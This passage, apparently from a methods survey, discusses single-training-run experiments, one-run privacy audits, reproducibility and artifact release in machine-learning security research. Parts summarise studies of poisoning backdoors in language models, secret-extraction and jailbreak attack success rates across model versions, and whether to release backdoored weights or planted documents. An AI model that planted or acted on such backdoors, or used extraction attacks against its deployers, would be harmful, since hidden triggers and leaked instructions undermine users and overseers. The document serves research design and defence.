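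Some of the ten experiments don't consist of many items. To test mathematical reasoning, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic problems. The resulting model solved 99.6% of new one-step problems, compared with 39.2% for the control. This compares two single models, as in earlier sections, and is convincing because the gap is so large. In the poisoning experiment, planted documents successfully created two backdoors, one that makes the model repeat its prompt and one that makes it write gibberish. But each backdoor is a single intervention, so testing it on many prompts repeats the measurement but not the intervention. All ten experiments share the cost of the run, but only those with many items gain replication from it.

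### Testing for interference

Sharing a run is a problem if one experiment changes the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution whichever other experiments are in the run. Checking this directly would take many full runs, so they use short continuations of an existing model:

1. Take a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B from step 100,000 and train it for 100 more steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens.
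2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data were absent.
3. Repeat this from the same checkpoint for every other experiment, and once with all the data together.
4. Subtract the outcomes obtained without any experimental data. This gives a table of how each experiment's data changed each outcome.
5. Train the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without experimental data and measure how much the outcomes fluctuate. A change counts as significant if it is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these measurements.

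Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the method on ordinary benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect a strong dependence. They found no significant effect of one of their own experiments on another. They got similar results with a later checkpoint of the same model, and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

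This result makes strong interference unlikely, but the test could miss moderate interference. It covered nine experiments, so there were 72 possible effects of one experiment on another. At a 5% false-positive rate, about four of these would have been significant by chance. None were significant, so the threshold is probably stricter than the 95% level that Bordt and Pawelczyk claim.

The continuations are also short and start late. As with branches from a late checkpoint, they can't show interference that builds up from the beginning of training. The verbatim-completion experiment was not testable at all, because it removed 1,000 sequences from the entire run, and leaving them out for 100 steps has no significant effect. (The fully trained model still completed 74.4% of them word for word.)

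The successful replications are separate evidence against strong interference between experiments, because the earlier studies found the same effects without the other experiments in the same training run. They are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size, because the models and training data differed from those in the original studies.

### Auditing privacy with coin flips

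Privacy researchers have developed the statistics of this design furthest. They want to know how much a trained model reveals about individual records in its training data. The usual standard is differential privacy. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S].$$

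With $\varepsilon = 0$, a record has no influence on the result. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing it can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This version is called pure differential privacy. A looser version adds a small constant $\delta$ to the bound.

A developer who trains with differential privacy has a mathematical proof that $\varepsilon$ is below some value, but the software may not match the proof. To check, an auditor attacks the trained model and derives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. If that bound is above the value in the proof, there is a mistake somewhere. Auditors traditionally train the model hundreds of times, with and without one record. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed that one run is enough if the auditor randomly includes or excludes each of many records.

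The auditor prepares a set of test records, known as canaries, and includes each in the training data with probability one half. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by how much the model's loss on it fell during training. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may abstain on the rest.

Differential privacy limits how often these guesses can be right. Before training, a canary is equally likely to be in or out. By the definition, the finished model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one of these possibilities as under the other. Having seen the model, the auditor can therefore have odds of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, which is a probability of

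$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

This limit applies to each canary even if the auditor knows which of the others were included. Correct guesses are therefore no more likely to reach a high total than heads are in the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that the scores are correlated because they all come from one model, but the bound still holds because independent coin flips decided which canaries were included.

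Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 600 are right. The observed rate of 60% corresponds to $\varepsilon = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, but some of the successes may be luck. For a bound with 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which 600 or more correct guesses would occur only 5% of the time. That value is 0.574, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.574}{0.426} \approx 0.30.$$

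A lower bound of 0.30 would contradict a developer's claim that $\varepsilon \le 0.1$, and the developer would have to look for an error. The bound would be consistent with a claim of $\varepsilon \le 8$, and the true value could lie anywhere between 0.30 and 8. If 6,000 of 10,000 guesses were right, the lower bound would rise to 0.37.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained on 50,000 small pictures, with 5,000 canaries and the looser definition of privacy. For procedures with proven limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The auditor could observe every training step and insert artificial updates. An auditor who sees only the final model gets weaker bounds.

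The bound also depends on how the auditor chooses the canaries and the number of guesses. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) finds that audit quality depends heavily on the canaries, and *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts them pixel by pixel. Good canaries make a valid audit more informative, but choosing the number of guesses after seeing the results can make the audit invalid. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the highest bound, which they acknowledge reduces the stated confidence. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also reports the maximum over a grid. Reporting the maximum introduces the same bias as reporting the best of several tuning runs. An auditor can avoid it by choosing the number of guesses on one set of canaries and computing the bound on another.

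### What another run might do

A low bound from one run doesn't show that the training procedure is private. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. Its $\varepsilon$ is infinite, so it has no privacy guarantee. But if the probability is 1%, the output will be empty in 99 out of 100 audits, and in those the auditor will do no better than guessing. More canaries don't help, because they all go through the same run.

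Keinan and colleagues identify two other reasons why a one-run audit can miss a leak. First, an algorithm may expose only a few records. One run then offers too few good guesses for a high bound, and any further guesses are about protected records. More runs can help, because the auditor can guess only about the exposed records each time. Second, an algorithm may mix the records together. If the output shows only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even, someone who knows which other canaries were included can work out the last one, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any single canary, even after repeating the same design.

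The interval from this kind of design is valid for the items in the run that the team carried out. It accounts for chance in which items the coin flips selected, but not for how another run would respond, so 600 correct guesses in this run don't imply about 600 in the next. A high audit result can still be strong evidence that the procedure as a whole violates its differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers every run and one sufficiently clear violation is enough to count strongly against it.

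### Safety questions that can be split into items

This design suits a question if the team can apply the intervention to separate items, measure the outcome for each item, and expect the items to have little effect on one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend it for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. None of their ten experiments measured refusal.

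| Safety question | Possible items | Can one run answer it for that run? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model memorize private records? | Records | Yes |
| How often must a fact appear before the model learns it? | Unrelated invented facts | Yes |
| How many planted documents does a backdoor need? | Backdoors with different triggers and doses | Partly, since learning one may affect the others |
| Does filtering remove knowledge of a dangerous field? | Facts from that field | Partly, since the model may infer a missing fact from related ones |
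| Does the model tend to refuse harmful requests? | None | No |
| Does narrow fine-tuning cause broad misalignment? | None | No |

Comparing topics within one training run can't measure the full effect of safety training on a model's overall tendency to refuse, because the training is supposed to generalize across topics. Suppose a team chooses half of 200 harmful topics at random and adds refusal examples only for those. Before this training, the model refuses 40% of requests on every topic. Afterwards, it refuses 80% on the chosen topics and 75% on the others. The examples raised refusal by 35 to 40 points, but the comparison within the run gives an effect of only 5 points, which is the extra benefit of having examples on the same topic. To measure the whole effect, the team needs to compare this model with one trained without the examples, which is again a comparison between training runs.

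The same applies to the filter in the opening example and to the synthetic documents about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*, which are meant to change the model's behaviour in general. Emergent misalignment consists entirely of effects on tasks outside the training data, so a design that assumes no such effects can't measure it.

A team that has to train several models anyway can add canaries or invented facts to each of them. This takes little extra compute and also yields information about $u$. Suppose that leaking test answers gives an advantage of 19 points in one run and 12 points in another run of the same recipe, each with a standard error of 1 point over questions. The difference of 7 points is five times its standard error, so the two runs did respond differently. Steinke and colleagues also suggest combining several runs with many records per run for privacy audits, which should give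 tighter bounds with far fewer runs than the traditional method.

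## Released code, weights and documentation in security research

Other researchers can run some of the repeats a team couldn't afford, but only if the team releases the code, weights and documentation they need. Releasing them matters more than usual when a result comes from a single training run, because nobody can recreate the same model from the paper alone.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

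Computer scientists distinguish three ways of checking a result. A team *repeats* its own result by getting it again with the same setup. Another team *reproduces* the result by getting it with the first team's setup, or *replicates* it by getting it with a setup of its own. Some older papers swap the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate". *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of machine-learning papers at security conferences, defines reproducing as getting consistent results from the same data, code and computing environment, and replicating as addressing the same question with different methods.

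With trained models, "the same setup" is ambiguous. Suppose the team from the opening example publishes its filtered model, which refused 84% of harmful requests. If a second team downloads the weights, runs the same prompts and also gets 84%, it has reproduced the measurement, but this supports a claim about that model only. If the second team instead trains a new model with the released code and data, it has still used the original setup, but the new model has its own pretraining effect $a$ and post-training effect $b$. If a third team filtered a different corpus with its own software, that would be a replication, and it would test the broader idea that such filtering makes models safer.

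A retrained model that scores differently doesn't refute the original result. Chang and colleagues estimate a spread of 3.4 points per model, which means two models from one recipe can be 9.5 points apart. Olszewski and colleagues counted a result as reproduced if they came within 5% of the published figure. For a refusal rate of 80%, that is 4 points, and two correct training runs would differ by more than that about 41% of the time. A fixed tolerance is reasonable for rerunning an evaluation, but the tolerance for retraining has to reflect the spread between runs.

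### What each kind of release makes possible

| Release | What another team can do with it | What it can estimate or check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model | Test it with new prompts and judges, or attack it by fine-tuning | This model's score, including $e$ |
| Weights of the base model | Repeat post-training with new seeds | $b$ |
| Earlier checkpoints, with the optimizer's stored values | Train new branches | The late part of $a$ |
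| Labels for each prompt | Compute new error bars and compare models prompt by prompt | Uncertainty over prompts |
| The model's answers | Label them with another judge | Judging errors |
| Code, data and data order | Train again | $a$ and $b$, one new run at a time |

Several studies in earlier sections depended on such releases. Chang and colleagues post-trained base models from DataDecide, and Qi and colleagues found the weakness in the TAR defence by attacking its published weights with new seeds. Bordt and Pawelczyk could use the original OLMo-2-1B as their control only because they had its initial weights, data and data order.

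Checkpoints are less useful without the optimizer's stored values. Most optimizers maintain running averages from recent steps, and a branch started from a checkpoint without them is not a true continuation of the run.

Labels for each prompt take up little storage and can change a conclusion, because they let readers measure variation that can't be calculated from the overall rate. Suppose a paper reports a refusal rate of 84% on 6,400 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.9 points if the prompts are independent. The labels show that the prompts come from 64 attack templates with 100 requests each, and that the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between templates. The standard error clustered by template is then $20/\sqrt{64}$, or 2.5 points, so the interval is about ±5 points.

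Released code can reveal errors that readers can't find in a written description. Hu, Zhang and colleagues needed POET's code to discover that its baseline stored numbers at low precision. But without the weights, other researchers must train the model themselves. Olszewski and colleagues examined 298 papers with code, and only 17% included a trained model.

### Why a published seed doesn't recreate the model

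A seed fixes the random numbers in a training program, but the software determines how the program uses them. A new library version may draw the numbers in a different order, and changing the number of GPUs may change how the batches are divided, so the same seed can produce different initial weights or a different order of examples.

Training runs that start identically can still produce different models, as Chang and colleagues found when they reran training with the same seed. Two of the reruns used the same kind of GPU and the same software, so a complete description of the computing environment would not have made the models match.

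Speck and Shepard got bit-identical models by training deterministically. This requires operations that always add numbers in the same order. Such operations are often slower, and they usually guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. For most large models, the saved weights are the only reliable record of what a run produced.

The seed is still worth publishing because a second team can compare its initial weights and first few hundred examples with the original's to check whether its software at least starts the same way. Downloaded weights need a similar check. Chang and colleagues had to convert DataDecide's checkpoints to another format and confirmed at each model size that the converted model's outputs matched those of the original code.

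### Unclear model versions

Checking a result requires knowing which model produced it. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed all 72 papers about language models and security that eight leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into a model's training. Every paper had at least one pitfall affecting all or part of its work, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they had.

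The most common pitfall was "model ambiguity", or too little detail to identify the exact model. It affected 53 papers throughout and another 9 in part. None of them discussed it, perhaps because a missing version number seems too trivial to mention as a limitation. Without these 62 cases, the share of pitfalls discussed would rise to about 21%. Papers discussed unchecked labels from automatic judges much more often, in 60% of cases.

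Evertz and colleagues show that the exact model version can matter a great deal. They re-implemented a published method for detecting hateful posts and ran it with three versions of the model that OpenAI offered. The original paper had named the model only as "GPT-4". The reported percentages correspond to 416 posts, 156 of them hateful.

| Version | Accuracy | Hateful posts found | Harmless posts flagged by mistake |
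|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 128 of 156 | 19 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 64 of 156 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 96 of 156 | 13 |

One version of the model found twice as many hateful posts as another. The model's explanations suggest that the later versions have a higher threshold for hate. Evertz and colleagues think more tailored prompts could correct this, but a reader who doesn't know which version was used can't tell whether a failed reproduction is due to the method or the model.

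In a second experiment, the researchers put a secret in each model's instructions and measured how often the model revealed it under about 1,000 attacks of 16 types. The attack success rate was 4.6% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for another. Evertz and colleagues also see notable differences between versions of the other OpenAI models, but some of these are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo's three versions scored 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.3%, and each figure has a standard error of nearly half a percentage point even if the attempts are independent.

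The name of an open model can be ambiguous too, because distributors often store the weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization). At 8 bits, the attack success rate for CodeLlama 7B was 14.3% with the copy from Ollama and 63.3% with the copy from TheBloke, two sources of quantized models. "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" therefore doesn't identify a model precisely enough to reproduce a security result. Even without quantization, the attack success rate for Llama 2 7B was 6.1% in one setup and 11.2% in the other.

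The nine pitfalls don't include relying on a single training run, so a paper could avoid all nine and still attribute a chance difference between two models to its method.

### What to record about a single run

Papers often omit basic information about training. Of the 744 papers that Olszewski and colleagues studied, published between 2013 and 2022, 267 did not describe the model's settings and 168 did not describe its training. *Tips*, a set of checklists for authors at the USENIX Security conference, calls for the exact computing environment, the exact commands that reproduce each claim, and the approximate resources each claim needs. These details are enough for software that gives the same result every time, but a result from one training run needs a fuller record.

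| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, numerical precision and software used to run it | Models with the same name can behave differently |
| Version of the corpus and the order of the examples | Others can retrain the model, train a paired run or check that the seed reached the data loader |
| Initial weights, and what each seed controls | The same seed can give different weights in other software |
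| Hardware, number of GPUs and software versions | They affect rounding and how the program divides the data |
| Training settings, and when the team chose the stopping point | A stopping point chosen after seeing the scores favours lucky checkpoints |
| Training loss over time, with interruptions and restarts | Readers can see whether the run was unusual |
| Which models share a pretraining run or checkpoint | Readers can count the independent runs |
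| Number of settings tried, and the seeds used to tune them | The best of many single runs is partly luck |
| Every failed, discarded or repeated run, with the reason | Readers can tell whether the published run was the only one or the best one |
| Result for every prompt, with its template and request | Others can compute error bars that suit their question |
| Judge's version and instructions, and a check against human labels | Judging errors don't show up in error bars over prompts |
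| Answers or prompts left out, and the rule for leaving them out | Exclusions can change a score |
| Predictions and analyses chosen in advance | Readers can separate tests from explanations found afterwards |
| Compute used for each stage | Others can work out what a repeat would take |

Documentation should state which released models share a checkpoint, so that readers don't have to infer the number of pretraining runs from the list of models, as they do with *Deep Ignorance*.

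Discarded runs are easy to leave out of the record, because each decision to discard one may seem reasonable at the time. Suppose a team sees a disappointing score, suspects a hardware fault, retrains the model and reports the better of the two scores. If nothing was wrong with the first run, the published score is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, that is 1.9 points, or nearly half of the 4-point gap in the opening example. Stopping a run because of a broken GPU causes no such bias if the team decides before it sees the score, so the record should include both the reason for the decision and when it was made.

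Chang and colleagues give two examples of less obvious details to document. They fixed each prediction, and the rule for interpreting the outcome, before running the experiment that tested it. They also report that one model gave no coherent answer to one of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, so any analysis that needs every model's full results uses the other 3,211. Readers can judge that this omission is harmless only because the paper reports it.

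### Artifact review at USENIX Security

Security conferences call the code, data, weights and instructions that accompany a paper its artifacts, and several have committees that check them. USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences in the field, made sharing the default for its 2025 edition, as USENIX's *Artifact Evaluation* explains. The 2026 process has four steps:

1. The authors list every artifact needed to evaluate the paper in an appendix called "Open Science", and give reviewers anonymous access. If they withhold something, the appendix has to explain why.
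2. The reviewers consider the explanation. If they reject it, the authors have to share the artifact or lose the paper.
3. After conditional acceptance, the artifact committee checks that everything the authors promised is publicly and permanently available. A repository such as Zenodo qualifies, but GitHub and personal websites don't. If the check fails, the conference withdraws its acceptance.
4. Authors can then ask the committee to test whether the artifacts work and whether they reproduce the main results. This step is optional.

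For the last step, USENIX's *Submission instructions* require an appendix that lists the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one. The appendix is especially useful for single-run papers because it can show whether reproducing a claim involves training a model or only testing one.

The committee awards a separate badge for each level. USENIX's *Badges* states that "Artifacts Available" does not require artifacts to work, be correct or be documented. "Artifacts Functional" means that the artifacts are complete, documented and can be run. The committee awards "Results Reproduced" only if it obtains results that support the main claims, within an allowed tolerance.

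The compulsory part of the process confirms that files exist, which is better than an expired link but doesn't show that anyone could run them. It is also unclear how far the rule extends to trained models. USENIX lists models among its examples of artifacts, and authors must share what is necessary to evaluate the paper's contribution. For a claim that rests on one training run, the weights seem necessary, since rerunning the code would produce a different model.

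The conference also invites papers that replicate earlier work, and USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* explicitly welcomes investigations of why a study fails to replicate. A team that retrains a published model and gets a different result could therefore publish an analysis of whether variation between runs explains the difference.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), another of the four leading conferences, relies more on encouragement:

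| | USENIX Security 2026 | IEEE S&P 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing artifacts | Required unless reviewers accept a reason | Strongly encouraged |
| Check of availability | Compulsory | Optional |
| Check of function and results | Optional | Optional |
| Artifacts that will never be public | Authors can still apply for the check of function and results | No review, though authors can delay release |
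| Running time of experiments | No limit in the call for artifacts | At most one day |

### When the result needs a large training run

The one-day limit rules out full retraining for most of the studies in the preceding sections. Pretraining one of Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models in a day would take about 31 GPUs, and pretraining a model from *Alignment Pretraining* would take more than 800. A day is enough to complete one of Chang and colleagues' post-training runs on two GPUs or to evaluate a finished model.

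For longer experiments, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* tells authors to design a scaled-down version and explain why it still supports the paper's analysis. Authors can give the committee anonymous access to any special hardware the experiment needs. SPLASH, a group of conferences on programming languages, asks for small, representative inputs when an evaluation takes a very long time, and warns that reviewers may not reproduce the full results.

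For a large language model, a scaled-down experiment could mean testing the released weights, continuing training briefly from a late checkpoint, or training a much smaller model. A short continuation checks that the training code runs. But none of these samples the pretraining effect $a$ at the paper's model size, so a paper can deserve its "reproduced" badge even if a second training run would give a different answer.

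Olszewski and colleagues faced the same problem when an artifact included training code but no trained model. Some models would have needed months of training, so they trained for ten hours and evaluated the result, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A model that fell short after ten hours might have matched the paper's results after full training, so a released checkpoint would also have given the original authors a fairer test.

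### Badges and actual sharing

The online tally *USENIX Security* lists 394 papers with available artifacts in 2025, of which 204 were functional and 150 reproduced. For the first of the two 2026 review cycles, it lists 149 available, 51 functional and 44 reproduced. These numbers match a count of the entries in the conference's own list, *Results*, which is some reason to trust the tally for 2025 too. The table adds the official counts for IEEE S&P (*Results*) and for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, or NDSS (*Results*).

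| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced, as a share of available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2023 | 138 | 119 | 96 | 70% |
| USENIX Security 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | 149 | 51 | 44 | 30% |
| NDSS 2026 | 112 | 97 | 70 | 63% |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 | 66% |

(The IEEE S&P list includes one paper twice, so its 56 entries cover 55 papers.)

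The fall from 70% to 38% at USENIX Security came when nearly all authors became required to submit artifacts in 2025, so it doesn't mean that artifacts got worse. Before then, the committee mostly saw artifacts from authors who had volunteered for review, many of whom wanted every badge. The number of papers with reproduced results still rose from 99 to 150.

Sixteen of the 149 titles on the 2026 list mention language models, and only two of these papers have the "reproduced" badge. Chance could explain why this share is lower than for the other papers, and papers often lack the badge only because their authors didn't apply for it. A survey of jailbreak attacks at IEEE S&P earned all three badges, so the subject itself doesn't prevent reproduction.

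More badges don't necessarily mean more sharing, because many authors may have shared their code before without asking anyone to check it. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, built a tool that finds links to artifacts in papers and applied it to nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing increased steadily over the period, with large differences between subfields. Recent policy changes coincided with a clear move to more stable hosting services, but not consistently with an increase in sharing.

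Olszewski and colleagues had earlier found no statistically significant change in code availability after 2020, when the first of these conferences introduced artifact review ($p = 0.068$). They concluded that the review committees had yet to achieve their goals. However, this result doesn't rule out an effect, and their data covered only three years of review.

Releasing code often didn't mean that others could run it. The researchers spent up to an hour fixing each artifact that didn't start, but 56% of the 298 artifacts never ran. Only 20% ran and reproduced the published results, or about 8% of all 744 papers. Just 4% ran and gave different results. Most failures came from broken or incomplete artifacts, so the study provides little evidence about how often the underlying findings were wrong.

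A badge for reproduced results doesn't guarantee that other researchers can build on the work. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts that had earned this badge at two smaller conferences. ISI, the institute behind the study, reports significant room for improvement in *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026). Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts* that artifact review has improved availability and quality without increasing reuse. They propose artifacts that run on public research infrastructure and that other teams can extend.

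This proposal suits expensive training runs particularly well. If each team that retrains a model adds its weights and results to a shared collection, the sample of runs grows even though no team pays for more than one or two. *PolyPythias* similarly added new runs to the existing Pythia models.

### Misuse risk and restricted access

Most of the records recommended above carry little risk. A list of failed runs or a plot of the training loss gives an attacker almost nothing. It is harder to decide whether to release weights, harmful answers and the material used in attacks.

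Chang and colleagues' list of releases includes their code, the weights of their post-trained models at three sizes and the judge's labels for each prompt, but not the roughly 9.6 million answers. By the human-corrected average of 28%, about 2.7 million of these answers are not refusals, and some presumably contain harmful instructions. Leaving the answers out limits further research only slightly, because the labels are enough to calculate new error bars and anyone can generate fresh answers from the weights. But outsiders can't check how the judge labelled the original answers, and the judge's errors in this study were large. A random sample of several hundred answers, available to researchers on request, would allow that check without publishing millions of harmful texts.

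The weights themselves probably add little danger. The models are small, come from base models that were already public, and have had safety training that the base models lacked.

O'Brien and colleagues had a stronger reason to release the *Deep Ignorance* models, because their claim concerns attackers who have the weights. Public release allows the most convincing test of that claim, in which other teams try attacks that the original team didn't think of.

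Deciding what to release is harder for poisoning studies. Hu, Hu and colleagues' result for the smallest share of planted documents comes from one run, and a new run that produced no backdoor wouldn't refute it. The most direct way to check the result is to test the original weights with the trigger. But releasing the weights means distributing a model with a working backdoor, which someone could mistake for an ordinary model. The planted documents could help an imitator more directly than the weights, and readers don't need them to test the finished model, so it makes sense to restrict the documents more tightly.

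USENIX accepts several reasons for withholding artifacts, including licensing, harm to the people studied and the risk that attackers will use a method before defences are in place. Authors can put sensitive material in a repository with restricted access, but they have to publish everything else, and the conference withdraws acceptance if they restrict material that isn't sensitive. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy supports delayed release, for example when authors have agreed to keep an attack secret for a time. Its rules exclude artifacts that will never become public.

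Delayed release works well for ordinary software because researchers can publish their attack code after the vendor fixes the flaw and users install the update. With open-weight models, there may never be a safe time to publish, because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded. This is the best argument for restricting some material indefinitely. A restricted repository at least preserves a permanent copy that a review committee can examine.

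The main argument against restricted access is that the authors often decide who gets it. They have little incentive to help a critic, and they may stop answering requests when they change jobs. Olszewski and colleagues were still waiting for access to the code of about 1% of the papers, in some cases after months. Authors can also use safety as an excuse, although 243 of the 269 papers that did not make their data available gave no reason. The USENIX rule addresses this by making reviewers judge the reason, but a reviewer may find it hard to tell how dangerous a dataset or model is. Withholding also achieves little if the paper describes the attack well enough for a competent attacker to rebuild it, and researchers who work on defences lose time rebuilding it too.

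Artifact review is a poor safeguard against harmful releases. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, points out that committees mainly check whether artifacts work and don't aim to find security risks. Automatic analysis of 1,388 artifacts from the four leading conferences found 132,431 possible security problems, about 95 per artifact. This count includes false positives and greatly overstates the number of real dangers. USENIX asks authors to flag artifacts that perform destructive operations, mainly so the committee can take precautions before running them.

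Losing the weights is the worst outcome for a model produced by one expensive training run, because other researchers can't recreate them the way they could rewrite lost evaluation code. Without the weights, nobody can settle a dispute about what the model did. Teams should archive the weights even when they can't publish them. An independent custodian, such as a university repository with published access criteria, would be better placed than the team to decide who may test them.
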